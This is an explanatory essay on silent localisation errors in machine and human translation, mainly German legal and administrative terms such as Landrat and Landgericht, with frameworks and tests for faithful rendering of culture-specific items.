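# Silent localisation errors in AI translation and what faithful output requires

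## What a silent localisation error is

A silent localisation error is a mistake in translation. Something from the reader's own culture takes the place of something foreign, the purpose of the translation gives no licence for the swap, and a reader who sees only the translation cannot tell that it happened. Localisation itself, the fitting of a text or product to a new market, is an ordinary and legitimate trade. The trouble starts when a translator, human or machine, localises unasked and leaves no trace. This German sentence, made up for illustration, offers three chances to do so:

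> Der Landrat legte gegen das Urteil des Amtsgerichts Berufung beim Landgericht ein.

An AI translator might return:

> The mayor appealed against the magistrates' court's ruling to the Crown Court.

A faithful version would run something like this:

> The district administrator (Landrat) appealed to the regional court (Landgericht) against the judgment of the local court (Amtsgericht).

The mayor version is good English, and it is right that somebody in local government appealed against a lower court's judgment to a higher court. The two court names also fit together, because the Crown Court is above the magistrates' courts in England. If the system had replaced only one of the names and written "appealed against the magistrates' court's ruling to the Landgericht", the mixture would have made most readers stop.

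Each noun in the translation refers to the wrong thing. In Germany, local courts hear both civil and criminal cases, and regional courts hear appeals from them in both fields, according to the European e-Justice Portal's *National ordinary courts*, for which Germany supplied the text. The German sentence could therefore describe a Landrat who had lost a dispute over the rent on a flat. In England and Wales, the Crown Court hears appeals from magistrates' courts in criminal cases, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Appeals process*. The UK government's guide *Appeal a magistrates’ court decision* describes that route for people who were able to plead guilty or not guilty. A British reader will therefore assume that the mayor stood trial for an offence, which nothing in the German supports.

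Translating "Landrat" as "mayor" is also an error, because the office belongs to a Landkreis, a district of many towns and villages that have their own mayors. A journalist working from the English would ring the wrong office. Potsdam-Mittelmark District's *County council* gives the English title as "district administrator (Landrat)" and describes the holder as the district's representative and the head of its administration. The district administration is also the lowest tier of the state's own administration, and Alb-Donau-Kreis' *The District Administration* explains that the Landrat alone is in charge of it in that role. No single official English title exists, so "district administrator" is one defensible choice among several. Landkreis Ludwigsburg's *Organs of the County* uses "President" for the same post. That variety is a good reason to keep the German word in brackets.

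Judging a translation by how natural it sounds does not help detect a silent localisation error. *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (2026), a benchmark for translating cultural terms, asks human evaluators to score naturalness from the position of a target-language reader and reserves the top mark for a translation "indistinguishable from original target-language writing in fluency and rhythm". The mayor sentence could earn that mark. It would lose points only for fidelity to the source, which the evaluators score separately.

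### The parts of the definition

A silent localisation error requires a culture-specific item, a word for something that belongs to one culture and has no ready counterpart in another. Wang and Di (2026), in *On the Systematic Challenges of Culturally Loaded Machine Translation*, describe such expressions as ones that a reader cannot fully understand without the cultural background. "Landrat", "Amtsgericht" and "Landgericht" are such items and also system-bound terms, because their meaning depends on one country's law and administration. If an AI system translated "Urteil" as "opinion", a sense the word has in other contexts, the translation would be wrong, but it would not be a localisation error.

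It also needs a substitution, in which an item from the reader's culture replaces the one in the source. "Magistrates' court" is a substitution because it names an existing English institution, while "local court" is only a description in English words. The legal translator's blog Transblawg makes much the same distinction, favouring "Local Court" for Amtsgericht because the phrase doesn't bring to mind a particular court in an English-speaking country, although New South Wales does have a Local Court. An earlier post, Transblawg's *‘Translating’ court names DE>EN* (2003), suggests giving an English name followed by the German in brackets at first mention, and the English name alone after that. The faithful version above follows the same pattern.

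Whether a substitution is an error also depends on the translation's purpose. Somebody adapting a German stage comedy for a theatre in Leeds may well want a mayor and a Crown Court, and nobody in the audience is worse off. The same words would be an error in a newspaper report or a bundle of evidence. Translation theorists disagree about how far a translator may adapt without instructions, so this condition is open to argument. Some substitutions do little harm on any theory. In the Japanese translation of the Chinese novel *Dream of the Red Chamber* that Wang and Di used, the Chinese word for the underworld becomes "the court of Enma", Enma being the Japanese name for King Yama. Yama judges the dead in both traditions, so a Japanese reader gets more or less the right picture.

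Last, the substitution has to be invisible to someone who reads only the translation. A bracketed original, a footnote or a single adjective can reveal it. *PETra* (2025), a corpus of passages where translators made background knowledge explicit, includes a case in which "FDA", the US Food and Drug Administration, became "American Ministry of Health". That is a loose description of the FDA, but readers can tell from the word "American" that the body is foreign, and anyone who cares about the details knows to look them up.

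How silent an error is also depends on the surrounding text. If the next sentence mentions Potsdam, an attentive British reader may wonder why there is a Crown Court there. "Mayor" would raise no such doubt, because Potsdam has one, so this substitution, the least conspicuous of the three in the example, could survive a careful proofreading of the English.

"Silent localisation error" is a descriptive label for something researchers classify under several other names. Translation scholars speak of domestication, which means fitting a text to the norms of the reader's culture and covers good decisions as well as bad ones. Wang and Di, who found that models mostly domesticate, use the word in this neutral sense, and their list of error types has only "mistranslation" for a case like the mayor. The closest term is "mis-substitution", from *From Words to Worlds* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026),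 a benchmark of Chinese-to-English translation. It describes a translation that uses a misleading or non-equivalent analogue from the target culture. Han and colleagues separate this from "sense error", a wrong referent that results from misinterpretation rather than deliberate cultural substitution. One can ask a human translator which it was, but the distinction is hard to apply to a machine's output, since "mayor" looks the same on the page either way. The definition used here therefore does not refer to intention. Unlike mis-substitution, it also requires that the change be unlicensed and unmarked.

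### Errors that resemble it

The same German sentence can go wrong in other ways. All the renderings below are constructed.

| English rendering | Kind of error | Could a reader of the English alone notice? |
|---|---|---|
| The mayor appealed against the magistrates' court's ruling to the Crown Court. | Silent localisation error | No |
| The land councillor appealed against the office court's judgment at the land court. | Overly literal translation | Usually, because the titles read oddly |
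| The district administrator appealed against the judgment. | Omission | No |
| An official appealed to a higher court against a lower court's judgment. | Neutralisation | In part, because the wording is vague |
| The courthouse is a short walk from the railway station. | Hallucination | Only if it clashes with the text around it |

Overly literal translation makes the opposite error, keeping the wording of the source but losing its meaning. Wang and Di give the example of the Chinese *bùyī*, a word for ordinary people. Its literal translation, "coarse clothes", makes an English reader think of fabric. Such errors are usually easy to notice, though not always. "Land court" for *Landgericht* looks harmless, but Scotland has a Land Court, which deals with farming disputes.

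Omission is as silent as substitution, since readers don't notice the absence of a court that the English never mentions. After an omission they know too little, but what remains on the page is true. The same holds for neutralisation, Han and colleagues' term for replacing a specific item with a generic one. A substitution like the mayor sentence, however, leaves readers with false beliefs about who appealed, in which court, and in what sort of case.

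Hallucination is the term most likely to cause confusion, because people now use it for almost any mistake an AI system makes, while translation research has used it more narrowly. *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (Guerreiro, Voita and Martins, 2022) defines it as output that is detached from the source. In one example, a German complaint that bus and underground tickets are too expensive, especially in Stockholm, becomes an English statement that the hotel is in the centre of Stockholm, close to the train station. The paper counts a mistranslated name as a separate kind of error, because it is a failed attempt to translate something in the source. By that test "mayor" is not a hallucination either, because it corresponds to a word in the German and is in the right place in the sentence.

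Some evidence supports separating hallucinations from lesser errors. Guerreiro and colleagues had professional translators annotate 3,415 outputs, deliberately chosen as likely to be faulty. Of these, 294 were hallucinations and 1,073 contained lesser errors. Several automatic warning signs tended to flag the same hallucination, while most lesser errors set off only one. The translation system predates today's large language models, so the proportions are a poor guide to current tools. Still, a check designed to catch detached text has no obvious reason to flag a localisation error.

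### How the systems produce a translation

Two kinds of system do most machine translation today. One is the neural machine translation (NMT) system, a neural network trained specifically to translate, using sentences paired with their translations. Guerreiro and colleagues, for example, trained theirs on two thirds of a collection of 5.8 million German–English pairs. Training gradually adjusts the network's internal numbers so that the human translator's words become more probable given the source.

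To translate a new sentence, the network turns the German into a long series of numbers and then builds the English one piece at a time, a piece being a word or part of a word. At every step it gives each piece in its vocabulary a probability, based on the German and on the English written so far. The probability of the whole translation is the product of the steps:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{L} P(y_k \mid y_{<k}, x)$$

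Here $x$ is the German sentence, $y$ is an English translation of $L$ pieces, $y_k$ is the piece at position $k$, and $y_{<k}$ is the sequence of pieces before it. Suppose that after "The" the system gives "mayor" a probability of 0.4 and "district" 0.3 (invented figures). The output will begin "The mayor" unless the probabilities of later words make a different translation more likely overall. Each choice also changes the probabilities of later pieces. Once the output contains "magistrates' court", "Crown Court" becomes more likely, because English writers often use the two together. This is how several substitutions can be consistent with one another.

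A general large language model (LLM) uses the same step-by-step prediction. Its developers train it on an enormous body of text in many languages, most of it not translation, and then train it further to follow instructions. In the formula, $x$ becomes everything the user typed: the request, the German sentence, and any remarks about audience or terminology. In practice, this means someone using an LLM can ask it to keep German court names in brackets, while an ordinary NMT system has no input for such a request, although some accept a list of fixed terms. When Han and colleagues compared the two, they prompted the LLMs with and without a worked example but ran the NMT systems in their standard settings.

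Neither kind of system has a built-in step that compares the powers of a Landrat with those of a mayor. François Yvon, a research director at the French research agency CNRS, told the BBC that the probable answer and the correct answer are different things, and that a technology based on probability may never be wholly reliable (reported by Colliander, 2026, in *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden*, for the Swedish news site Realtid). He is right, but the probable word is usually also the correct one, or nobody would use these systems. The risk is concentrated where a rare foreign term has a familiar English near-equivalent.

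### Human translators do it too

Human translators made these errors before machines did. In *Through the Lens of History*, published in a Canadian government language journal, Jean Delisle (2012) collected cases from published books and official documents. One comes from a short story by F. Scott Fitzgerald that mentions the "5 & 10", a kind of American shop that sold cheap goods. A translator from France turned it into "Prisunic", a French chain that did not exist in North America. Delisle thinks a Canadian translator would probably have written "5-10-15", the name such shops had in French at the time.

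Prisunic fits the definition fairly well. A French reader would know at once what sort of shop it was, and few would know that it had no American branches. It is more debatable whether the translation's purpose justified the change. The story is set in America, and the translation adds something that was never there. A defender could say that a short story is there to be enjoyed and that the name of a shop hardly matters, but a plain phrase for a cheap variety store would have been just as easy to read.

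Delisle most harshly criticises the French version of *Barney's Version*, Mordecai Richler's novel about Montréal. In it, children attend a *lycée*, as they would in France, and an ice hockey referee hands out a red card, as in football. Delisle concedes that the translation is readable but objects that it strips the book of its North American character. An official Canadian document also called the House of Commons the *hémicycle*, a word that suits the semicircular French National Assembly but not the rectangular Canadian chamber. Delisle mostly blames gaps in the translators' knowledge of the world, which even competent linguists can have.

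Machine translation changes how many of these errors occur and who is there to notice them. *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate* (Yao, 2026), the company's own anniversary post, reports that people translate around one trillion words a month through Google's products alone. At an illustrative rate of one silent localisation error per million words, that would be a million errors a month. A publisher's translator usually has an editor, and sometimes a reviewer like Delisle who knows both countries, but many people who paste a German judgment into a translation app do so because they cannot read German. Colliander also reports remarks made to the BBC by Carol Bereuter, a medical translator, who finds errors much harder to spot now that AI text sounds natural. Bereuter had seen a machine turn the symbol for "micro" into "milli", which multiplies a dose by a thousand.

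## Deciding what a faithful rendering must keep

A translator has roughly six options for the German word "Landrat", ranging from keeping it to replacing it with an office from the reader's own country. Theorists have argued for decades about how far a translator should adapt a text in this way, partly because some were thinking of the Bible and others of novels or commercial work. Their reasons still help to decide what a rendering must keep.

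### Six renderings of one word

| Choice | English | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the foreign word | the Landrat | Asserts nothing false, and anyone can look it up | Most readers learn only that it is a German title |
| Keep it with a gloss | the Landrat, the elected head of the district's administration | Exact and easy to trace | Slows the sentence, and the gloss may be wrong |
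| Translate it literally | the land councillor | Shows how the German word is built | Suggests a council member, or somebody who deals with land |
| Use a neutral description | the head of the district administration | True and readable | Hides the title |
| Use a functional equivalent | the county executive (for Americans) | Gives a quick idea of the job | Brings in American powers and hides some German ones |
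| Substitute | the mayor | Costs the reader no effort | Names a different office |

The version recommended earlier, "district administrator (Landrat)", combines two of these, a descriptive English title and the original word.

The best-known scale of this kind comes from Javier Franco Aixelá, a translation scholar at the University of Alicante. Franco Aixelá (2013), in *Itens Culturais-Específicos em Tradução*, the Portuguese version of an essay published in English in 1996, ranks eleven strategies by how much they manipulate the foreign culture. Five conserve the reference by repeating it, adapting its spelling, translating it linguistically, or explaining it, either in a note or within the text. The other six are using a synonym, a better-known item from the foreign culture, a neutral term, or an item from the reader's own culture, deleting the reference, and inventing one that is not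 in the source. Most of the examples are Spanish. "Grand Jury" becomes *gran jurado*, which makes sense to a Spaniard only as something American, since Spain had hardly ever had juries. Corned beef becomes slices of ham, and a dollar becomes a *duro*, a Spanish coin.

Franco Aixelá places literal translation ahead of the gloss because a gloss adds words that the author did not write. The table puts the gloss first because it leaves the foreign word in place. Franco Aixelá also uses "substitution" for strategies ranging from synonyms to deletion, whereas here it means only replacing an item with one from the reader's culture, which the essay calls naturalisation.

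Eirlys Davies doubted in 2003 that anyone could rank such strategies on a single scale. "Landrat" gives her doubt some support, because "land councillor" is closer to the German than "head of the district administration" but misleads more. The scale measures distance from the source, which is only a rough guide to error.

People also use the term "functional equivalent" in two ways. Here it means the target system's nearest institution or concept with a similar role. *The translation of culturally specific items* (Dickins, 2012) explains that the British scholar Peter Newmark used it more loosely. Newmark's examples include "Polish parliament" for *Sejm*, which is closer to a neutral description. He called a local replacement a "cultural equivalent", as when the French *le cyclisme* becomes cricket for British readers and baseball for Americans. Dickins finds the functional category the harder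 of the two to understand.

"County executive" is a fair functional equivalent of *Landrat* for American readers, because some American counties elect an executive to run the county's administration. "Mayor" is not a fair equivalent for any reader. Under *Art. 37 Landratsamt* in Gesetze Bayern, Bavaria's online collection of its laws, the Landrat's office supervises the district's municipalities on the state's behalf. Mayors run those municipalities, so "mayor" names someone the office supervises. Britain has no close match. Councillors choose a council leader from among themselves, a council's chief executive is an employee, and neither oversees towns for central government.

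A gloss can also be wrong. Glossing "Landrat" as "elected head of the district's administration" suits Bavaria today, where voters generally elect the Landrat for six years, according to *County election; implementation*, a page on the state's service website, Bayernportal. The same gloss would be wrong in a translation of a 1985 report from North Rhine-Westphalia, because the Landrat there was then an honorary figure with ceremonial duties and another official, the Oberkreisdirektor, ran the administration.

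Even "district" is not a settled translation. The Bavarian page uses "County election" in its heading and "district administrator" in its text. *Prof. Dr. Hans-Günter Henneke, Member of the Advisory Board*, on the website of the Stabilitätsrat, the council that monitors German public budgets, mentions a "German County Association". Some translators write "county" for Americans and "district" for the British. Either works if the German word appears beside it, but without it, someone who reads two articles about the same place may think the county and the district are different places.

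### What the theorists wanted

Eugene Nida, an American linguist who worked on Bible translation, distinguished formal equivalence, which follows the wording and grammar of the source, from dynamic equivalence, in which the translation's readers respond essentially as the original's readers did. Franco Aixelá mentions a case that shows the appeal of dynamic equivalence, the old argument over how to translate the biblical lamb for people who have never seen one or don't associate it with innocence. A literal translation would not convey the lamb's symbolic meaning to these readers.

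Dynamic equivalence is not a general licence to substitute, and it does not support "mayor" in the sentence about the appeal. The word leaves English readers with beliefs that the German readers did not have, and in a text meant to inform, what readers believe afterwards is most of the response that the principle aims to preserve. Nida came to feel that people had misunderstood the term, and later preferred "functional equivalence" (a third use of that phrase, this time about whole texts).

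Newmark's answer depends on the text. Semantic translation stays close to the source's meaning and suits writing where the author's exact words matter, such as literature or a political statement. Communicative translation aims for the effect on the target reader, and Newmark recommended it for most other writing, including journalism and public notices. This is sensible advice, but "communicative" can cover a great deal, from using a more natural word order to replacing cycling with cricket. Dickins contrasts Newmark's use of the term with a much narrower one, which covers only replacing one culture's stock phrase with another's. In the example given, Chinese strangers who meet ask how many people are in each other's families, and the English version has a remark about the weather. Unlike a court report, neither phrase is meant to convey information, so the swap misleads nobody.

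In *The Translator's Invisibility* (1995), the American translator and scholar Lawrence Venuti argues that English-language publishing rewards translations that read like originals, and that this fluent domestication erases what was foreign in the text. He saw foreignisation, which keeps the difference visible, as the ethical choice. Part of his case rests on unequal trade between languages. Franco Aixelá cites Venuti's figures for 1984 to 1990, when translations made up 3.5% of books published in the United States and 2.5% in the United Kingdom. In Spain, they made up a quarter of books published in 1979.

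Of these positions, Venuti's comes closest to describing the harm in a silent localisation error, because fluency hides the error. His remedy of resisting fluency fits less well. "Land councillor" is not fluent, but it leaves the reader no better informed, because a term can look foreign without being accurate.

Hans Vermeer introduced skopos theory, from the Greek for "purpose", in 1978. He held that a client commissions a translation for an audience, and that the purpose decides the method. In the form he developed with Katharina Reiss, a translation must, in order of priority, serve its purpose, make sense to its readers and stay consistent with the source. By these rules, the same German page can properly be translated with a Crown Court in it for a stage comedy and without one for a bundle of evidence. The worry is that a client could order almost anything and call it a translation.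 Christiane Nord, a later theorist in the same school, answered with a duty of loyalty, under which the translator also owes something to the author and to readers who expect the translation to represent the original.

The theory also assumes that somebody has written a brief. People who paste a letter into a translation app usually haven't, and "translate this into English" gives no purpose, so some default is needed. Keeping the foreign item is the safer default, because a reader who finds "district administrator (Landrat)" heavy can ask for something simpler, while a reader who gets "mayor" has no reason to question it.

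### Four tests

The tests below are a synthesis of these positions, and none of the theorists proposed them in this form. A rendering is faithful if:

1. it names the same thing as the source, however loosely;
2. it keeps the attributes of that thing on which the text relies;
3. a reader can trace it back to the source item;
4. the translator has marked any departure from the first three conditions, or agreed it with the people concerned.

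The naming test is easy to pass. "A senior local official" is vague, but it is true of a Landrat, and "mayor" is false.

Under the attributes test, the translator doesn't have to preserve everything. The test borrows from Franco Aixelá's definition of a culture-specific item, in which an item's status depends on the text and the pair of languages as well as on the word. T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* begins by calling April the cruellest month, which is hard to translate into Spanish or German because the poetic month of spring in those languages is May. A character's birthday in April poses no such problem. Similarly, a Landrat's term of office matters in an article about elections and hardly anywhere else.

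A translated name is traceable if someone who knows only English could use it to find the right office in Germany. Putting the original term in brackets is the simplest way to allow this, but a shared list can also work. The European Commission's *Country Compendium* (2025), a companion to its English style guide, lists original terms for national bodies and regions with suggested English translations. If translators follow it and say so, readers can find the original term without seeing it in brackets each time.

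The other tests find departures, and the last one decides whether a departure is an error. It also raises the question of who has to agree to the departure. A newspaper editor may be happy with "mayor", but the readers who will act on the article have not been consulted, so they need a marker in the text. For theatre audiences, a poster saying "adapted from the German" serves as the marker. Sometimes convention makes a marker unnecessary. Spanish writers call Queen Elizabeth *la reina Isabel*, and Franco Aixelá does not count this as a cultural substitution, since no Spanish reader would conclude that the queen was not English.

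### News, contracts, novels and advertisements

Suppose a German newspaper reports that the Landrat has objected to a municipality's budget. Translating "Landrat" as "mayor" turns an objection from a supervising authority into a dispute within the municipality. This fails the naming test, and also the attributes test, because the text relies on the Landrat's power to supervise. "District administrator (Landrat)" at first mention passes all the tests, provided that the article makes the supervision clear. In a radio bulletin, which can't use brackets, "the head of the district administration, which supervises the town" would be reasonable. Listeners would find it harder to trace the official from that description, though the town's name would help.

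A translated contract must above all make clear exactly who or what it refers to. If a sale of farmland takes effect only once the Landratsamt (the Landrat's office) has approved it, the buyer must know exactly which office that is. A buyer who reads "town hall" will apply to the wrong office, and one who reads "county office" may do so too. The translation therefore has to include the German name. The English beside it is a convenience, and elegance hardly matters. The parties can mark a departure from the German name in the definitions clause, by agreeing that "the Authority" means the Landratsamt of a particular district, and the simpler English term is then harmless.

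A novel allows more freedom, and practice has changed over time. Franco Aixelá compared how three Spanish translations of Dashiell Hammett's detective novel *The Maltese Falcon* handled its 226 proper names and 57 other cultural references. The 1933 version, a cheap news-stand paperback, dropped 18.8% of the names and deleted or neutralised more than 60% of the other references. Hammett's characters eat pickled pigs' feet, but in this version they just eat together. The 1969 and 1992 versions appeared in literary series and kept about 90% of the names and two thirds of the other references. Three translations of one book cannot establish a general rule, as the essay acknowledges, but they suggest that a publisher's idea of the book has a considerable effect on what the translation keeps.

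The 1933 readers met English street names and surnames on every page, so the book felt foreign, even though much of what the characters ate, drove or said to the police had lost its local detail. An AI translation creates the same mixture when it keeps the district name "Potsdam-Mittelmark" but turns the district's Landrat into a mayor, and the correct place name makes the wrong office more believable.

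A novel with a Landrat in it may rely more on his rank and distance than on his legal powers. The translator could leave "the Landrat" unexplained, and readers would learn from the story to fear him. Footnotes are a poor answer here. Franco Aixelá found only one explanatory note for a cultural reference in the translations studied, on the gangster Arnold Rothstein. Leaving a term unexplained still differs from replacing it, as the complaints about the French *Barney's Version* showed.

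A translated advertisement can depart further from its source. Suppose a country inn's German slogan means "Even the Landrat eats here". The joke depends only on the diner being a local bigwig, so "Even the mayor eats here" keeps it. If the innkeeper approves, nothing is lost, because customers don't read a slogan to learn about German government. But if the advertisement includes a photograph of a real Landrat, the slogan is an endorsement by an identifiable person, and calling that person a mayor makes it false.

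### When the client wants substitution

The slogan suggests a wider objection. Readers often prefer a text that feels local, and companies pay for that. On this view, a model that writes "mayor" provides good service, and tests that favour the original reflect specialists' taste.

The best evidence for this objection comes from *Be My Cheese?* (Van Doren, Ford and colleagues, 2026), a study by Appen, a company that supplies human evaluators and data for AI. Seven large language models translated five English marketing emails, adapted from real campaigns, for 15 places, including Egypt, Mexico, Kenya and Taiwan. Each model was prompted to translate the email "for use in" the language and the country. Five native speakers in each place, 75 in all, read the English and the translations. They scored whole emails from 0 (serious failures) to 3 (very good or nearly perfect), then scored 25 chosen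 phrases on the same scale, producing 13,125 phrase ratings. They were told to judge as a customer who had received the email, considering how well it targeted local traditions and how true it was to the original.

The average score for a whole email was 1.68. GPT-5 scored highest at 2.10, followed by Claude Sonnet 3.7 (listed as Sonnet 4 in the appendix) at 1.97 and Mistral Medium 3.1 at 1.84, but the differences among these three were not statistically significant. Aya Expanse 8B, a much smaller model, scored lowest at 1.09. The kind of phrase mattered more than the choice of model. Holiday references averaged 2.20 and other cultural concepts 2.19, while idioms averaged 1.65 and puns 1.45. Models also left idioms in English more often than any other kind of phrase. Slator's trade-press report *Cultural Localization Remains a Weak Spot for AI Translation, Appen Says* suggests that models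 may do this to avoid a bad adaptation, but the study did not test why.

Raters marked models down for poor adaptation, and Van Doren and colleagues conclude that the models need to get better at it. Their scores complicate this a little, because even in marketing, where adaptation is the job, these customers were less satisfied with each of the seven models' fidelity to the content (1.79 on average) than with its appropriateness to the audience (2.02).

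The study is limited as evidence about offices and courts. Its "cultural concepts" were words such as "koozies" (insulating sleeves for drinks) and "sweetheart", and no phrase named an institution. Raters agreed only moderately, scoring 0.45 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better with puns.

The emails do show why adaptation can be the right choice. A swimwear email announces Labor Day and tells customers to pack a beach bag. In the United States, the holiday falls in early September and marks the end of summer. In South Africa, one of the 15 places, the workers' holiday is on 1 May, and September is early spring. A translation that kept the American holiday would be accurate but useless there, and a sensible client would want a different occasion. The cheese shop's subject line, "Will you brie mine?",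 needs a new pun in nearly every language.

The same cheese email offers delivery throughout New York City. If a model changed this to Nairobi for the Kenyan version, the email would offer a service the shop does not provide. The deodorant email promises 24-hour odour protection, and the bakery's birthday treat is available only through its app. A client who approves new jokes has not agreed to change facts like these. A translator should know which things the client has given permission to adapt. The instruction "For use in Kenya" is a start, but it leaves much of this to guesswork.

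An adaptation the client has agreed to is not an error, because an error is a failure to do what the translation set out to do. The new pun replaces something in the source on purpose, the client knows about it, and customers read the text as an advertisement, not as a record of the English email. None of this is true of "mayor". The person who asked for the German sentence in English wanted to know who had appealed. They might well have accepted "mayor" if they had been told what it left out, but nobody told them.

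## Rendering legal terms and the names of courts

Legal terms and the names of courts are the hardest culture-specific items to translate. A translator without a good name for a dish can describe the food, but a crime or a court exists only because a particular country's law created it, and its meaning depends on that country's rules. If a translation uses the nearest term from another legal system, readers will apply that system's rules, usually without noticing.

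### Why the nearest term misleads

American "larceny" often becomes *hurto* in Spanish, but larceny covers more, according to Killman's *Machine translation and legal terminology*. In Spanish law, theft is *hurto* if the thief uses no force to get at the property and *robo* if the thief does, for instance by breaking into a building or vehicle. If an American police report records a larceny in which a thief smashed a car window and took a laptop, a Spanish reader would take *hurto* to mean that nobody broke anything, so the translator needs *robo*. If the laptop had been lying on an empty café table, *hurto* would be correct. The choice depends on what happened, so a translator can't settle it with a dictionary.

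The same problem arises in translation into English from civil-law systems, the codified systems of most of continental Europe. A Romanian *magistrat* can be a judge or a prosecutor, as Vinci (2026) explains in *Bridging legal cultures*, while an English magistrate only judges cases, and only in the lower courts. Most English magistrates are unpaid volunteers. A Romanian headline about the arrest of a *magistrat* might concern a senior prosecutor, but "magistrate" would make English readers think of someone who hears minor cases such as shoplifting. The words look so alike that even a reviewer comparing both texts could miss the error.

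Susan Šarčević, whose *New Approach to Legal Translation* (1997) is a standard work, calls such pairs incongruent, meaning that the concepts overlap only partly. She measures the overlap by dividing each concept's features into essential ones, without which it would be a different concept, and accidental ones. Near equivalents share all their essential features and most of the accidental ones. Partial equivalents share most of the essential features and some of the accidental ones. Concepts that share few or no essential features are not equivalent, even if no closer term exists. Translators can normally use a near equivalent, but can use a partial equivalent only in some contexts.

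On this account, "larceny" and *hurto* are partial equivalents. Both mean taking somebody's property without permission, but the absence of force is essential to *hurto* and not to larceny. The scheme's weakness is that translators have to judge for themselves which features are essential. Šarčević's answer is to look at the term's legal effects. In a passage Vinci quotes, she says a legal translation should achieve the legal effects its author intended. A translated police report has no legal effect of its own in Spain, so its translator has to ask which effects of the American term the report relies on.

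### A procedure for choosing

The steps below combine Šarčević's comparison with the habits of working translators.

1. Find the legal effect that the text relies on, meaning what follows from this term under the source system's law.
2. Compare the candidate's features with those of the original term, beginning with the features that produce that effect.
3. Look for an official translation.
4. Choose a gloss, a neutral name or a functional equivalent.

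A German civil court can refer the parties to a *Güterichter*, a judge who holds settlement talks but has no power to decide the case. Most texts that mention a Güterichter rely on that lack of power. Kizińska (2026), in *Translation techniques in German-Polish translation of civil mediation terms using AI tools*, examined how DeepL and ChatGPT-5 translated the word into Polish. DeepL offered *sędzia pokoju*, justice of the peace. Justices of the peace do decide cases, so this translation gets the most important feature wrong, and a Polish author whom Kizińska quotes states that a Güterichter is not one. ChatGPT offered "judge for mediation (conciliation judge)", which describes the role without suggesting false powers. Kizińska classes both answers as descriptions because neither is an established Polish legal term. That seems too generous to DeepL, since Polish readers know justices of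 the peace from their own history and from abroad.

Killman notes that translators often have to use an institution's own designations even where other wordings would make equal sense. EU directives, for instance, have an official title in every EU language. An official name can still be unclear to readers, though. The German district that gives its Landrat the English title "President" may do so, but the title still needs the German word beside it.

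A functional equivalent will do if it shares every feature that the text relies on. Otherwise, a neutral name is enough for readers who only need to identify the court or office, and a gloss is better for those who need to know what powers it has. Killman adds that the choice also depends on the genre and on whether the text lays down rules or describes them, so the same term may need different treatment in a statute and in a textbook.

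### Amtsgericht, Landgericht and Oberlandesgericht

The Amtsgericht, Landgericht and Oberlandesgericht are the three lower tiers of Germany's ordinary courts, below the Bundesgerichtshof. The Landgericht is awkward to translate because it both hears appeals and tries the more serious cases. The Oberlandesgericht mostly hears appeals but also holds some trials, for example in terrorism cases. An English name that describes only one of a court's roles will be wrong when the court is acting in the other.

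Margaret Marks, the legal translator who writes Transblawg, starts by asking what the translation is for and who will read it. BBC News once reported that Ryanair could not use "Duesseldorf" in the name of an airport 70 kilometres from that city. BBC News called the court, a Landgericht, "a German court" and then "the court in Cologne", which was all its readers needed. If the court matters at all in the text, Marks wants the German name to appear at least once.

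Comparing features rules out all the obvious English candidates. "Crown Court", as the mayor sentence showed, suggests a criminal case, and "County Court" would make readers in England and Wales assume a civil one. Marks thinks the neutral-sounding "District court" would confuse Americans as a name for the *Bezirksgericht*, Austria's lowest court, though it might give Irish readers the right impression. Patent lawyers add to the confusion by writing "Düsseldorf District Court" for that city's Landgericht, which is not a lowest court.

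German courts do have official English names, however. Marks reports that the German Foreign Office suggests "Local Court" for Amtsgericht, and agrees that it sounds like a court of first instance (one where cases begin) for minor matters. The English version of Germany's Courts Constitution Act also uses "Local Court", along with "Regional Court" for Landgericht and "Higher Regional Court" for Oberlandesgericht. Marks expands such names into two schemes in Transblawg's *German courts in English texts*.

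| Court | English-first scheme, first mention | Later mentions | German-first scheme, first mention | Later mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amtsgericht | Local court of first instance (Amtsgericht) | Local court | Amtsgericht (lower trial court, *or* local court of first instance) | Amtsgericht |
| Landgericht | Regional court of first instance (Landgericht) | Regional court | Landgericht (higher trial court, *or* regional court of first instance) | Landgericht |
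| Oberlandesgericht | Higher regional court of appeal (Oberlandesgericht) | Higher regional court | Oberlandesgericht (intermediate court of appeal, *or* higher regional court of appeal) | Oberlandesgericht |

The English-first scheme allows for the double roles. Marks calls a Landgericht hearing an appeal just "regional court", and an Oberlandesgericht holding a trial just "higher regional court". The German-first scheme has no such rule, so the translator has to notice that "higher trial court" is the wrong gloss for a Landgericht hearing an appeal.

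In the sentence about the Landrat, the Landgericht is hearing an appeal, so the English-first scheme gives "The district administrator (Landrat) appealed to the regional court (Landgericht) against the judgment of the local court of first instance (Amtsgericht)." The words "of first instance" are optional, since an appeal already implies an earlier judgment. If the case was criminal, the losing side could then go to the Oberlandesgericht with a *Revision*, in which the judges review only questions of law. English uses "appeal" both for this and for *Berufung*, the procedure named in the original sentence, in which the court can look at the facts again. A translator who needs both terms should write "appeal on points of law" for *Revision* and "the higher regional court of appeal (Oberlandesgericht)" for the court.

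The choice of scheme depends on the readers. The English-first scheme suits clients who dislike German words in an English text. The German-first scheme makes every mention traceable. This can matter even in translations made for Britain or America because, as Marks points out, they can lead to further texts that end up back in Germany, read by people whose first language is not English.

An English name like "local court" works partly as a label. A colleague of Marks used to joke that a translator could even write "Rice Pudding (Bezirksgericht)" and remain comprehensible. The German name in brackets does let the reader trace the court, but it can't correct a misleading English name. Unlike "Rice Pudding", "Crown Court (Landgericht)" would give the reader false information about the court.

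### What courts demand of a translation

Hong Kong's courts work in Chinese and English, and the territory treats translated statutes and translated judgments differently. In 1987 it gave the Chinese text of its statutes equal legal status with the English, and by May 1997 translators had finished all 514 existing ordinances, as Sin, Xuan and colleagues (2025) recount in *Solving the Unsolvable*. The Chinese term in an ordinance is therefore law, and a term narrower than the English one would leave judges with two versions of the same rule. The judiciary's position is that a translated judgment has no legal status and only the original is authentic.

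A translated judgment can therefore include glosses and original terms in brackets with little drawback, since a lawyer who relies on it will check the original. It must still convey the law accurately and use terms consistently. Sin and colleagues, who are building an AI platform to translate judgments, assess translations on whether they preserve the legal meaning, read coherently and use an appropriate style. By default, the platform takes its terms from the Department of Justice's glossaries. Human translators have not always used the official terms. In the Chinese version of one 2021 judgment, court translators rendered the word "judgment" in two ways, neither of which was the official one.

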